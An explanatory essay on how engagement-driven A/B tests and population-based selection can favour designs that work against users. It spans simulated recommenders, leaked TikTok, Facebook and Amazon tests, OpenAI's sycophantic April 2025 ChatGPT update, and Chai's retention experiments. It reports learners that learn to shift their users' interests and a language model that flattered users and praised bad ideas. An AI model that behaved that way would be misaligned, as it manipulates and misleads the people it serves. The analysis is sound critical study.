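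Part of this is unsurprising because, as Krueger and colleagues emphasize, the model's rules make users change under any recommender. A more accurate recommender also tends to show people what they already like, which would reinforce their interests even without selection. Comparing recommenders with equal accuracy is therefore more informative. Above about 60% accuracy, recommenders under selection had shifted both the audience and its interests more than those without it, but below 60% they had shifted both less. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the revealed incentive. The smaller shifts below 60% may also have a simpler explanation, since recommenders under selection got through that range sooner and had less time to change anyone.

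The results held for other rates of change as long as the initial mix of users was roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests. The researchers suspect that interests have to change slowly because every change forces the recommender to revise its predictions.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, object that small networks with population-based training don't represent current recommendation algorithms, and they simulate a system trained by reinforcement learning instead. Their objection limits how far the experiment's results apply to real recommenders. It weakens the argument about A/B tests less, because that argument is about whether selection can produce far-sighted behaviour from a learner too simple to plan.

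### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment. With N learners, learner i works in environment (i + t) mod N at step t. If N is larger than the interval between rounds of selection, no learner returns to an environment before the next round. When a learner gives up immediate reward for a later benefit, that benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next.

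In the five-learner example, rotation reverses the outcome. Each round, the defector moves into an environment that a cooperator has just left and earns +1/2. The cooperator that follows it inherits a defection and gets −1. The defector has the best score, so the outer loop copies it, and myopic behaviour spreads.

In both unit tests, context swapping reduced far-sighted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and the Q-learner passed every time. The main exception involved small populations and short intervals. Ten learners with an interval of 1 still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

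Swapping failed in the simulated news site. With population-based training, it had no significant effect on how fast or how far users shifted, and without population-based training, it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think swapping doesn't suit that setting because the 20 populations of users diverge, so a recommender that works well for one may work badly for another.

### How far ahead an A/B test can select

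*Non-myopia stories* extends the argument to people. It treats engineers' tuning of a training setup as an outer loop that can also select for non-myopia. An A/B testing programme fits this description, even if every model in the product learns only from the next click.

The horizon of this selection depends on how long users stay in the same arm. Suppose a daily quiz annoys people at first and lowers the share who open the app by 0.10 percentage points. It also builds a habit that eventually adds 0.50 points, with half of the remaining gain arriving every 30 days. After t days, the effect is

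−0.10 + 0.50 × (1 − 2^(−t/30))

which approaches +0.40. The table shows what tests of different lengths would measure if each user stayed in one arm throughout.

| Days in the same arm | Effect on the last day | Average effect over the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| 14 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| 28 | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| 90 | +0.34 | +0.19 |

A company that averages over a two-week test rejects the quiz, and one that tests for four weeks launches it if the sample is large enough. Nobody has to predict that the habit will form. The two-week test would also favour the quiz if the company looked only at the final day. By then, users in the treatment arm have had the quiz for two weeks, so their behaviour reflects the design's past effects. This is the correlation between policy and state from the prisoner's dilemma, and it can let even a one-day metric capture effects that take longer than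 a day to develop.

If the software randomly reassigns users at the start of each test, people who formed the habit in the quiz test are spread evenly across both arms of the next one. If the company has launched the quiz, everyone has it, and any further growth in the habit raises the results in both arms equally. The next test therefore doesn't measure the benefit that the quiz created. Re-randomizing between tests resembles context swapping, although nobody introduced it for that purpose. Google's cookie-day groups, which got a changed page for only one day, come closest to the researchers' version. A company that compared only such groups would miss almost everything users learn.

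If re-randomization works this way, the time users stay in the same arm limits how far ahead the outer loop can directly select. A two-week test can favour habits that start to improve the measured outcome within two weeks, but not a design whose only benefits come in month six. A year-long holdout extends the limit, and so does a surrogate index, which predicts the later outcome. A company could also extend it without noticing by leaving the same users in the treatment arm from one test to the next. A longer horizon isn't always worse for users, because it also exposes designs that slowly drive them away.

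Long-term effects can still spread as side effects of a short-run gain, as the unmeasured pressure did in the earlier example of a thousand tests.

### Where the comparison with A/B tests is weak

Population-based training copies a learner's parameters, so its successors inherit everything it has learned, including behaviors that nobody has identified. When a company launches a new notification or reward definition, it usually copies only a design or a setting, and the inner loop then learns the weights. The outer loop can still influence those weights, but less directly. Launching a trained ranking model with its weights would be closer to the simulation.

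Neither the outer loop nor a product launch copies the changes in users. When the outer loop copies a successful recommender into another copy of the news site, the recommender encounters users who have not yet changed in the same way, just as a launched design reaches people who were never in its treatment arm. A policy that did well only because it had changed its own users will lose that advantage unless it changes the new users too.

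Selection in the simulations was also frequent. With copying every 10 steps, a 300-step run includes 30 rounds of selection, whereas 30 consecutive two-week A/B tests would take 60 weeks. Large platforms run thousands of tests at once, but most of these concern different parts of the product and don't compete with each other as members of one population do. Population-based training also selected among up to 1,000 learners in the unit tests, while an A/B test often has only two arms.

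The simulated news site had a reader arrive at every step, however many had been driven away, so it did not penalize a recommender for losing the types of reader whose behavior it predicted badly. An A/B test that counts everyone originally assigned to each arm would record those departures as a loss, but it would give much less protection against a feed that narrows people's interests while they keep visiting.

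Commenters on *Non-myopia stories* also disagreed about what kind of program this selection produces. One argued that copying the best stamp collectors would create a program that repeats behaviours similar to those that brought stamps in the past, not one that works out how to get the most stamps. Another replied that programs able to look ahead would do better and so displace the others. That could happen only if the population contained such programs. The unit tests contained none, since a single number can't represent a plan, but they still produced behaviour that sacrificed immediate reward for later gain.

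An A/B test requires even less of the product, because engineers supply the candidates and the test compares their results. The hardest assumption to carry over is that a product can change its users at all. Krueger and colleagues built that assumption into their simulation, where every exposure to a topic increased a reader's interest in it. Real readers can get bored, hear about other things from friends or put the phone away, so the size of any lasting change has to be measured on real products.

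## What have engagement tests selected in apps and subscriptions?

Companies rarely publish tests in which a business metric and their users' interests conflicted. The public knows about such tests mostly from leaked documents and lawsuits. In the most informative cases, a fall in engagement or sign-ups led a company to choose a design that protected users less. In others, a company measured how much a protection reduced engagement, but nobody has shown that the result changed the product.

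### Facebook's "bad for the world" test

The clearest case is a Facebook test that The New York Times reported in November 2020 in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*. Facebook had asked users to rate posts as good or bad for the world, and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. Its engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would rate as bad, then moved those posts lower in the news feed. In an early test, users saw fewer of these posts, as intended, but they also opened Facebook less often, which the company tracks as "sessions".

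The team then tried demoting such posts less strongly. This version left more of them in the feed but did not reduce sessions, and Facebook launched it. The newspaper quoted an internal summary in which the team called the first results good except for the fall in sessions. The account therefore rests on Facebook's own documents, but no court has examined it.

Sessions served as a guardrail metric here, so the test favoured a version that kept more harmful posts in the feed, even if nobody at Facebook wanted them there. Facebook had chosen users' ratings as its measure of quality, and it gave up some of the improvement in them to protect sessions. The ratings do not prove that the stronger version was better for users, since people may rate a news report about a war as bad for the world when it is still worth reading.

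A rule of this kind can become stricter as a company's measurements improve. Suppose that demoting bad posts at full strength lowers sessions by 0.2%, and that weaker versions lower them proportionally less. If the company launches the strongest version that causes no detectable loss, and its tests can detect a loss of 0.1%, it will choose a version just below half strength. With four times as many users, its tests can detect a loss of 0.05%, and it will choose one just below a quarter. Small tests let harmful changes through, as explained earlier in the discussion of neutral launches, but they also let through protections that slightly reduce engagement.

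### A time limit judged by time spent

TikTok introduced a daily screen-time limit of 60 minutes for minors in March 2023. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that an executive approved it on condition that it had little effect on the company's "core metrics". *TikTok Aware Design Harmful To Children, Complaint Says*, Silicon's account of the state's complaint, reports that TikTok judged the limit's success partly by whether media coverage improved public trust, but not by whether teenagers spent less time on the app. TikTok planned to revisit the design if it cut teenagers' use by more than 10%. In an internal experiment, the time-limit prompts lowered their average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

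That is a fall of 1.4%. The 10% threshold would have allowed the average to drop to about 98 minutes before anyone reconsidered the design. A version that held every teenager to an hour, as the feature's name promised, would have cut the average to 60 minutes or less, a fall of at least 45%, and the guardrail would have flagged it.

These are allegations, and they became public by accident, because readers could recover the redacted passages by copying them into another document. In NPR's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024), a TikTok spokesman replied that the complaint picked misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context. He also pointed out that TikTok had introduced default time limits voluntarily, which is a fair point, since a company that cared only about minutes watched could have offered no limit. The reported passages also don't mention TikTok testing and rejecting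 a stronger version, so they show that it placed a condition on the launch, but not that it chose between two designs, as Facebook did.

### The safeguard withheld from one user in ten

A much larger TikTok test concerned the recommendation algorithm. In late 2021 the company developed a way to interrupt long runs of similar videos. Engadget's *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment* quotes a company statement from the time, which said that some categories of content may be harmless in a single video but "problematic if viewed in clusters". The company's examples included loneliness and extreme dieting.

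By early 2022, TikTok had given the safeguard to 90% of its US users and kept the other 10%, about 15 million people, on the old algorithm. TikTok's staff called this very large single-feature holdout a backtest. They discussed it in a 14-page internal document from March 2023, which TikTok later had to hand over in litigation and which is still under court seal. Bloomberg Businessweek revealed the document's contents on August 4, 2026, in an article reposted by nooneplannedthis in *The Headline Shook Me*.

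TikTok staff called the choice of which users to affect "a delicate balance" between keeping people safe and being able to see how the safeguard changed core metrics and the number of daily active users. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026) quotes this as the company's reason for leaving the safeguard off for some people.

Keeping 10% of users on the old algorithm, rather than 1%, would have let TikTok notice changes in daily use of a few hundredths of a percentage point. Suppose that half of 150 million users open the app on a given day. Comparing a 10% holdout of 15 million people with the other 135 million gives a standard error of about 0.014 percentage points. With a 1% holdout of 1.5 million, it would be about 0.041 points, three times as large. If the safeguard had reduced daily use by 0.05 points, or 75,000 people a day, TikTok would almost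 certainly have detected the loss with the larger holdout and would usually have missed it with the smaller one.

The document recommended shrinking such groups to less than 1% of users and keeping people in them for seven days, down from six months or a year. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users* reports that the document also warned that even a 1% group would leave at least 1.8 million people without the update. Together, these changes would cut the total days users spend unprotected by a factor of at least 260, but they would also make slow effects harder to see. If effects emerged at the pace that participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop estimated for ranking changes, only about 15% of the final effect on daily use would be visible on the seventh day.

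TikTok told Bloomberg that the test was routine, that it was meant to check whether safety changes worked as intended, and that the company has since refined its methods. A former leader of one of TikTok's trust and safety teams agreed that such tests are common in the industry, but said this one used far too large a control group and should have excluded minors and dangerous material such as videos about suicide.

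### What the records can show about harm

TikTok wrote the document because Bloomberg had asked in 2023 about a 16-year-old user who died by suicide in February 2022. About three weeks before his death, the software had placed his account in the group without the safeguard. TikTok's staff found that the app had repeatedly recommended videos about suicide, self-harm and depression to him. Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges* cautions that these findings show what he saw and why the safeguard was off, but not that TikTok caused his death.

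They also don't show what his feed would have contained with the safeguard on. The safeguard may have removed most such videos from other people's feeds, or only some. TikTok could have estimated the average effect from the test, because it had assigned users at random and could have counted these videos in both groups. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked for this comparison, every metric that TikTok had used, and the number of minors in each group. They set a deadline of September 1.

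New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has since added the test to a lawsuit the state filed in 2024. She alleges that TikTok made these users' experience less safe by design. In a court filing reported in Carville and Mekelburg's *TikTok accused by New York AG of secretly testing safety features*, the company confirms that part of its traffic may keep the "original experience" during a test, but disputes that this makes the platform less safe for those users.

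One side compares the control group with its own experience in the month before the test, and by that measure nothing in the algorithm had changed for them. The other side compares them with the other 90% of users, who had a protection that TikTok had already built and launched. An A/B test makes the second comparison, which is also closer to the counterfactual idea of harm discussed earlier, but it does not settle what TikTok owed the control group. A small, short control group may be justified when nobody knows whether a safeguard works, but the case for it is weaker when the main uncertainty is about its effect on daily active users.

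It is also unclear whether TikTok based any decision on the engagement result. *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, asks whether TikTok would have withdrawn the safeguard if it had hurt the metrics, but concedes that a company may treat such metrics as only one of several considerations. TikTok had launched the safeguard to nearly everyone before the long measurement began, and no published document shows that the company weakened it afterwards. An answer to the senators' second question, whether TikTok had ever dropped or significantly changed a safety feature after finding that it could affect engagement, would be more direct evidence of selection than the backtest is.

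### A reset button that did nothing

The amended New York complaint also describes a test of Algo Refresh, a tool TikTok introduced in March 2023 that lets people reset their recommendations, for instance when their feed has filled with videos they do not want. James alleges that some people who used it got a placebo, which appeared to work but left their recommendations unchanged. A court unsealed the allegations on October 7, 2026, and Novak Jones (2026) reported them for Reuters the same day in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*.

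According to Biometric Update's account of the complaint, TikTok assigned more than 19,000 users to a placebo group before the launch, more than 28,000 in April and more than 16,000 in May. The total of over 63,000 may include some people more than once. The company allegedly compared these groups with users of the working tool on time spent on TikTok and advertising revenue. A product manager for digital well-being objected that the feature was meant to give people control and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". Another employee defended the technique as a common way to test products.

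The technique does have a statistical advantage. People who press a reset button are probably less happy with their feeds than people who don't, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. The company could instead offer the button to a random half of all users and compare everyone in the two halves. But if only 1% of people press it, any effect on them shrinks a hundredfold in the average. In general, if a share p of users press the button, then

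M = N / p²

where N is the number of button-pressers per arm in a placebo test and M is the number of users per arm that the fair comparison without a placebo would need for the same statistical power. (This assumes that time spent varies equally among people who press the button and people who don't.) With N at 28,000 and p at 1%, M is 280 million, well above the 170 million users that NPR gave for the whole United States in 2024. A fake button finds the people who want a reset in both arms, so a few tens of thousands are enough.

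TikTok could have kept most of this advantage without deceiving anyone. It could have told users that their reset would take effect within the next week, chosen each user's day at random, and compared users who had been reset with those still waiting. The comparison would have covered only a few days, and knowing about the delay might have changed how people behaved, but everyone would have got the reset they requested. Patients in placebo-controlled medical trials agree beforehand that they may receive a placebo.

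The two alleged measures are also weak evidence of whether the tool helped. Someone who resets a distressing feed may then spend less time watching because they feel better, or more because they enjoy the new videos, and the tool has worked in both cases. To find out whether it helped, TikTok would have had to count the unwanted videos or ask people.

New York also alleges that even the working version changed recommendations for only 200 videos, after which the algorithm went back to using the person's earlier history. At 30 seconds a video, that is 100 minutes, slightly less than the average teenager watched in a day in the time-limit experiment. TikTok disputes the state's description of the tool and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new products and features to see how they work in practice. The published allegations do not include the results of the placebo tests or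 link them to the 200-video limit, so they support a complaint about deception more strongly than a claim that testing selected a weaker tool.

### Prime and the subscriber who could not leave

Subscriptions raise a different problem, because a company can keep charging customers who have lost interest. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, its paid membership programme. The agency alleged that Amazon's checkout pages enrolled people who had not meant to subscribe, and that cancelling took them through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon's staff called the cancellation process Iliad, after Homer's long epic about the Trojan War. The FTC also alleged that Amazon's leaders slowed or rejected changes that would have made cancelling easier, because those changes hurt profits.

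In the best-known account of the tests themselves, Business Insider reported in 2022, citing internal documents, that Amazon had tested clearer sign-up pages and shelved them when fewer people subscribed. It also reported that Prime cancellations fell by 14% at one point in 2017, after the Iliad process launched. The sign-up tests resemble the Facebook case, with new subscriptions as the deciding metric. The 14% figure compares two periods, so other changes may explain part of the fall. Amazon rejected the FTC's claims and said it made joining and leaving Prime clear and simple.

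A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that Amazon had broken the law by collecting customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Amazon settled the same month for $2.5 billion, before a verdict on the claims about cancellation. It did not admit wrongdoing, but agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

A retention metric cannot separate a good service from a difficult exit. Let w be the share of subscribers who want to leave in a given month and c the probability that someone who wants to leave manages to cancel. Then

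retention = 1 − w × c

Suppose 100 of 1,000 subscribers want to leave and 95 of them succeed, so retention is 90.5%. A longer cancellation process lowers the number who succeed to 60, and retention rises to 94%. A better service could also raise retention to 94%, with the original process, by reducing the number who want to leave to about 63. Retention depends only on the product of w, the share of subscribers who want to leave, and c, the share of those who succeed, so the two changes look the same in the test results, however many subscribers take part.

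Sign-ups have the same weakness, because someone who joins by mistake counts as much as someone who joins by choice. A company can separate the cases with a second measure, such as how many people start to cancel and give up, how many subscribers never use the service, or how many are surprised to learn that they have a subscription. If the launch rule ignores these measures, a version that makes canceling harder wins because it scores better on the measures the company chose.

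### Settlements and laws

The large settlements of 2026 changed what some companies must offer teenagers, but they do not appear to regulate experiments. Carville and Mekelburg report that Meta agreed to alter its platforms and pay up to $18 billion to settle with nearly every US state. $5.3 billion of that depends on whether TikTok and Snap commit to similar changes and make comparable contributions. TikTok agreed in September to change its platform for teenagers and to settle with Alabama for up to $300 million, although NPR's *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms* (2026) gives the sum as $100 million. None of these reports mentions a limit on testing. A settlement could still restrict some tests indirectly, because a company that must give every teenager a protection cannot withhold it from a holdout group.

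New York's rules on addictive feeds, which take effect in January 2027, will require covered platforms to get parental consent before they show minors certain personalized feeds or send them notifications at night. The rules will keep those designs from most minors regardless of how well the designs perform in a test. The Kids Online Safety Act, a bill sponsored by Blackburn and Blumenthal, would go further by requiring platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms such as compulsive use. A Senate committee advanced it in August 2026, but the version the House passed in June leaves out this duty.

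Few laws deal with experiments directly. A Minnesota law that took effect in July 2025 requires social media platforms to publish information about product experiments on 1,000 or more users, including the conditions and results. US senators first introduced the DETOUR Act in 2019, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would require large platforms to get informed consent for behavioural or psychological experiments on users, set up independent review boards, and regularly disclose tests meant to raise engagement.

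The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks, such as harm to minors and to mental health, every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Regulators can ask them to explain how they design and test their recommendation algorithms. The act oversees each platform as a whole, and does not require users to consent to each A/B test or an ethics board to approve it.

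All of TikTok's reported tests were larger than Minnesota's threshold, but they took place before the law existed. Public disclosure would probably have made the fake reset button hard to defend. It would have helped less with the time limit, because the problem was the conditions for approval, and a description of the experiment need not include those. Consent also has a weakness, because people who agree to unspecified "product testing" when they open an account learn nothing about what a company may withhold from them.

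Even questions from lawmakers have produced little information. After a 2023 hearing, members of Congress asked TikTok to list every case in which A/B testing of its algorithm had harmed users. The company replied that safety was of the utmost importance and that its content rules also applied during tests. Its answer, dated two months after the internal document, did not mention the backtest.

### A sample chosen by leaks and lawyers

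These cases do not show how often tests work against users. Plaintiffs' lawyers look for documents that help their case, and employees seldom leak results from a test that made an app load faster. Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok handed over more than six million internal documents in one set of lawsuits, according to the Bloomberg article, and the public has read only a tiny fraction of them. After NPR's 2026 report on employees' depositions, a TikTok spokesman called the citations "cherry-picked at the behest of trial lawyers". That correctly describes how the sample was selected, but it is not evidence that a particular quotation is misleading.

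The resulting bias can be very large. Suppose that engagement conflicts with users' interests in only 1% of tests, and that these tests are 100 times as likely as ordinary ones to become public. Of 10,000 tests, 100 involve a conflict and 9,900 do not. If 1 in 10 of the conflict tests and 1 in 1,000 of the ordinary ones become public, people will hear about roughly 10 of each, so about half of the publicly known tests will involve a conflict, 50 times the true share. Companies' own publications have different biases, since a firm has good reason to publicize tests in which restraint raised retention. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 ChatGPT update is a rare example of a company describing a damaging launch that its A/B tests had favoured.

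Other pressures limit the public evidence of conflicts. TikTok settled all five personal injury cases that had been due for trial in 2026, so no jury examined its documents in those cases. The documents NPR reviewed indicate that TikTok avoided surveying its users' ages because it feared having to give the results to the FTC. If so, the threat of disclosure can also discourage a company from measuring harm. The document about the backtest exists only because a journalist asked about one user.

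State cases are still producing new material. Rhode Island sued TikTok on November 23, 2026, according to National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #518* (2026). But more documents chosen in the same way will not give a rate. In their letter, the senators ask for something closer to a complete record, a list of every US experiment since 2019 in which TikTok withheld, disabled, delayed or reduced a protection for users. Researchers would also need the protections that TikTok tested and never launched. They could then check whether the protections that launched had reduced engagement less than those that did not, and whether they had protected users less.

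## What happened when ChatGPT updates were chosen by A/B test?

In April 2025 OpenAI launched a ChatGPT update that had done well in A/B tests but flattered users, praised poor ideas, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of the mistake, and employees later gave reporters more details. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* defines as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

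### From candidate "HH" to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, the large language model that was then ChatGPT's default. Engineers tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model. They checked it with offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions and need no users, and with safety evaluations. Expert staff also talked to it at length, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

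*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI chose the April update. Engineers produced many candidates and A/B tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI launched HH even though Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that it felt off because it did too much to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

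| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts giving the update to all users. |
| Friday, April 25 | The rollout finishes. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announces improved "intelligence and personality". |
| Saturday and Sunday, April 26–27 | Users complain of absurd flattery while staff monitor the launch. Late on Sunday, engineers change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. |
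| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI begins restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours. |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes its second, longer account. |

OpenAI rolled back to the previous version, called GG, from late March. The company described GG as more balanced, but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. The rollback therefore left milder sycophancy in place.

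The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. HH was available to everyone for less than a week, so it can't explain crises that developed over months. The cases also don't show how many of these people would have become ill without the chatbot.

### How training produced the flattery

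OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals rate the model's answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Teams that later examined HH concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

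OpenAI had already been training models on users' choices. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) write in a Wall Street Journal report, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, that an internal shift towards user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The longer text of the report that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* describes the method, which staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. ChatGPT asked people which of two answers they preferred, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices.

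A common way to learn from such choices is to give each answer a score r, fitted so that

P(user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

OpenAI may use a different formula, but this one shows how a slight preference can become a consistent pressure. If users choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, that answer's score is 0.2 higher. Training would then push the model towards flattery whenever it had the option.

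Early versions of GPT-4o that were trained heavily on user signals barely improved on internal evaluations of science and reasoning, according to people who worked on them. These versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and pick one. Using the signals also raised the number of daily ChatGPT users, and one person who had worked on the model called the gain "a 'wow' bump". The report gives no figure or experimental design for this gain. Some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe.

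The two accounts differ slightly about what was new in April 2025. OpenAI may have trained earlier versions on side-by-side choices and added thumbs ratings only then. But its first post about the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs ratings as part of how the company normally shapes its models.

### What the A/B test contributed

If the "handful" of candidates was five, choosing one of them provided at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information, which is far too little to teach a model how to flatter. The model had already learned that in training, from a very large number of individual reactions, and the A/B test helped it reach everyone. Because the test selected among models that were already trained, the April update can't show what selection would do alone.

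How much the A/B test contributed to the problem depends on how sycophantic the losing candidates were. If they were all as sycophantic as HH, the test merely failed to catch the problem. If some were much less so, users' preferences and return visits may have led OpenAI to pick the most sycophantic one. Neither OpenAI's posts nor the newspaper reports compare the candidates' sycophancy.

The test was also a poor check on the training because both used the same kinds of evidence. Engineers had trained the model to earn approval, then measured approval with thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. OpenAI tracked a "win rate" based on such comparisons. A good result confirmed that the training had increased approval, but it gave little independent evidence that the answers were better. Return visits were a partly separate measure, but flattery can also bring people back.

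An average can also miss severe harm to a few people. After releasing a later model, GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose an A/B test has 100,000 people in each arm, and a sycophantic model raises this share by a fifth. The treatment arm would then contain 84 such people instead of 70. Two random groups would typically differ by about 12, so the test could not distinguish the increase from chance. A test with a million people per arm probably could. But OpenAI would first have had to count these people, and in the spring of 2025 it was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

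### Why good changes can be harmful together

The April update included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have made the model sycophantic.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward signal falls by 1.0 for every unit of flattery in an answer, and each of three new signals rises by 0.4. If engineers add one new signal, the total reward falls by 0.6 per unit, so training discourages flattery. With two new signals, it falls by 0.2. With all three, it rises by 0.2, so training encourages flattery. Testing the new signals one at a time would not reveal the problem, because the primary signal outweighs each of them separately.

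The actual changes were more varied, and only the user feedback is clearly a reward signal in OpenAI's description. OpenAI found that memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations, sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI evaluated the one combination of changes that it planned to launch. It did not need to test every possible combination, which no company could do, since ten changes can form 1,013 groups of two or more. The combined model passed because OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

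### Expert judgement against test results

OpenAI and three employees gave conflicting accounts of how clear the warning was. The company wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style, although some said the model "felt" slightly off. But the employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. OpenAI had an interest in making the warning look vague, while employees whose advice it had ignored may remember it as clearer than it was. In both accounts, the company gave the numbers more weight than the testers' impressions.

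The Bing data showed that engineers can hardly predict which of their ideas will work, and companies run A/B tests partly to overrule them. Bing's engineers were predicting how users would respond, but OpenAI's testers were also judging whether the model behaved as it should. The company's Model Spec, its written principles for model behaviour, explicitly discourages sycophancy. An A/B test can't refute a judgement that an answer is dishonest, even if it shows that testers were wrong to expect users to dislike the answer.

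A good test result can strengthen such a warning, as in another invented example. Suppose one candidate in five is too flattering. Because users enjoy flattery, 90% of the flattering candidates pass the A/B test, compared with 60% of the sound ones. Testers sense something off in 70% of the flattering candidates and 20% of the sound ones, regardless of the A/B result. The table gives the probability that a candidate is too flattering.

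| What the company knows | Probability that the candidate is too flattering |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| It passed the A/B test | 27% |
| Testers sensed something off | 47% |
| Both | 57% |

A manager who was reassured by the A/B result would therefore have updated in the wrong direction. The real probabilities are unknown, and the calculation depends on the assumption that flattering candidates pass more often. That assumption is plausible, since OpenAI has said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

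In his blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the A/B tests and automated evaluations over the vibe checks. He also compared OpenAI's second post to a good report on a system outage. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and wrote that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals.

### Chai's retention experiments

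Two years earlier, a smaller company, Chai Research, had published experiments on user retention. Its app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make these conversations more engaging so that more people would return.

They started with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, and trained it further on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then trained a second, smaller model to predict whether a reply would engage the user. It learned from 50 million partial conversations taken from logs, which nobody had labelled by hand. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it. Other versions used star ratings or whether the user asked for a different reply.

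For each message, the chatbot drafted several replies, four in the early experiments, and the app sent the one that the second model predicted would score highest. This method did not change the chatbot's weights. Irvine and colleagues described it as a first step before using reinforcement learning.

Each scoring model first went through an A/B test, usually lasting 12 hours, that compared the average length of conversations. If it beat the previous best, it went through a second test, which ran for 30 days with at least 10,000 new users in each arm and measured how many came back. The best results were conversations 70% longer and retention more than 30% higher than with the same chatbot without a scoring model.

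These gains are far larger than the fractions of a percent that mature platforms look for. If 10% of new users would normally have been active on day 30, a 30% relative increase would bring the figure to 13%. With 10,000 users in each arm, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.45 percentage points, so the gain would be easy to detect even with this modest sample. A young product with a weak model probably had much more room to improve than Bing or YouTube. The gain in conversation length also grew with the amount of training data, by about 11 percentage points for each tenfold increase in examples on the trend that Irvine and colleagues fitted.

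Chai's experiments isolate the effect of selection better than the ChatGPT case does. Chai trained its scoring models only on events within a conversation, and it did not use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to bring people back the next month. But it screened the scoring models by conversation length and then checked them against 30-day retention. This process raised long-run use even though neither the scoring models nor the chatbot was trained to increase it.

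The study by Irvine and colleagues does not show that the winning replies manipulated anyone. They assumed that people talk longer and return because they enjoy themselves, and the outcomes they describe do not include measures of loneliness, dependence or regret. A reply that keeps a conversation going because it is funny gets the same label as one that makes someone feel guilty about leaving.

*Blending Is All You Need*, a follow-up from Chai, acknowledges that retention may not match what the company really cares about. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) uses time spent per user instead, and models how it changes as αtᵞ, where t is the time since the test began, α sets the initial level and γ sets how quickly use fades. The ratio between a test chatbot and the control is then

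(α_test / α_control) × t^(γ_test − γ_control)

Suppose t is measured in days, and a new chatbot gets 10% less use than the control on the first day but has a γ that is 0.05 higher. The two get equal use after about eight days, and by day 30 the new chatbot gets 7% more. As with the daily quiz, a company that decided after three days would reject the new chatbot, while one that waited a month would launch it.

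### What OpenAI changed, and what it kept measuring

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat faults such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. Its first post also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The value of that promise depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction, because HH had appealed to the company partly by making users more likely to return each day.

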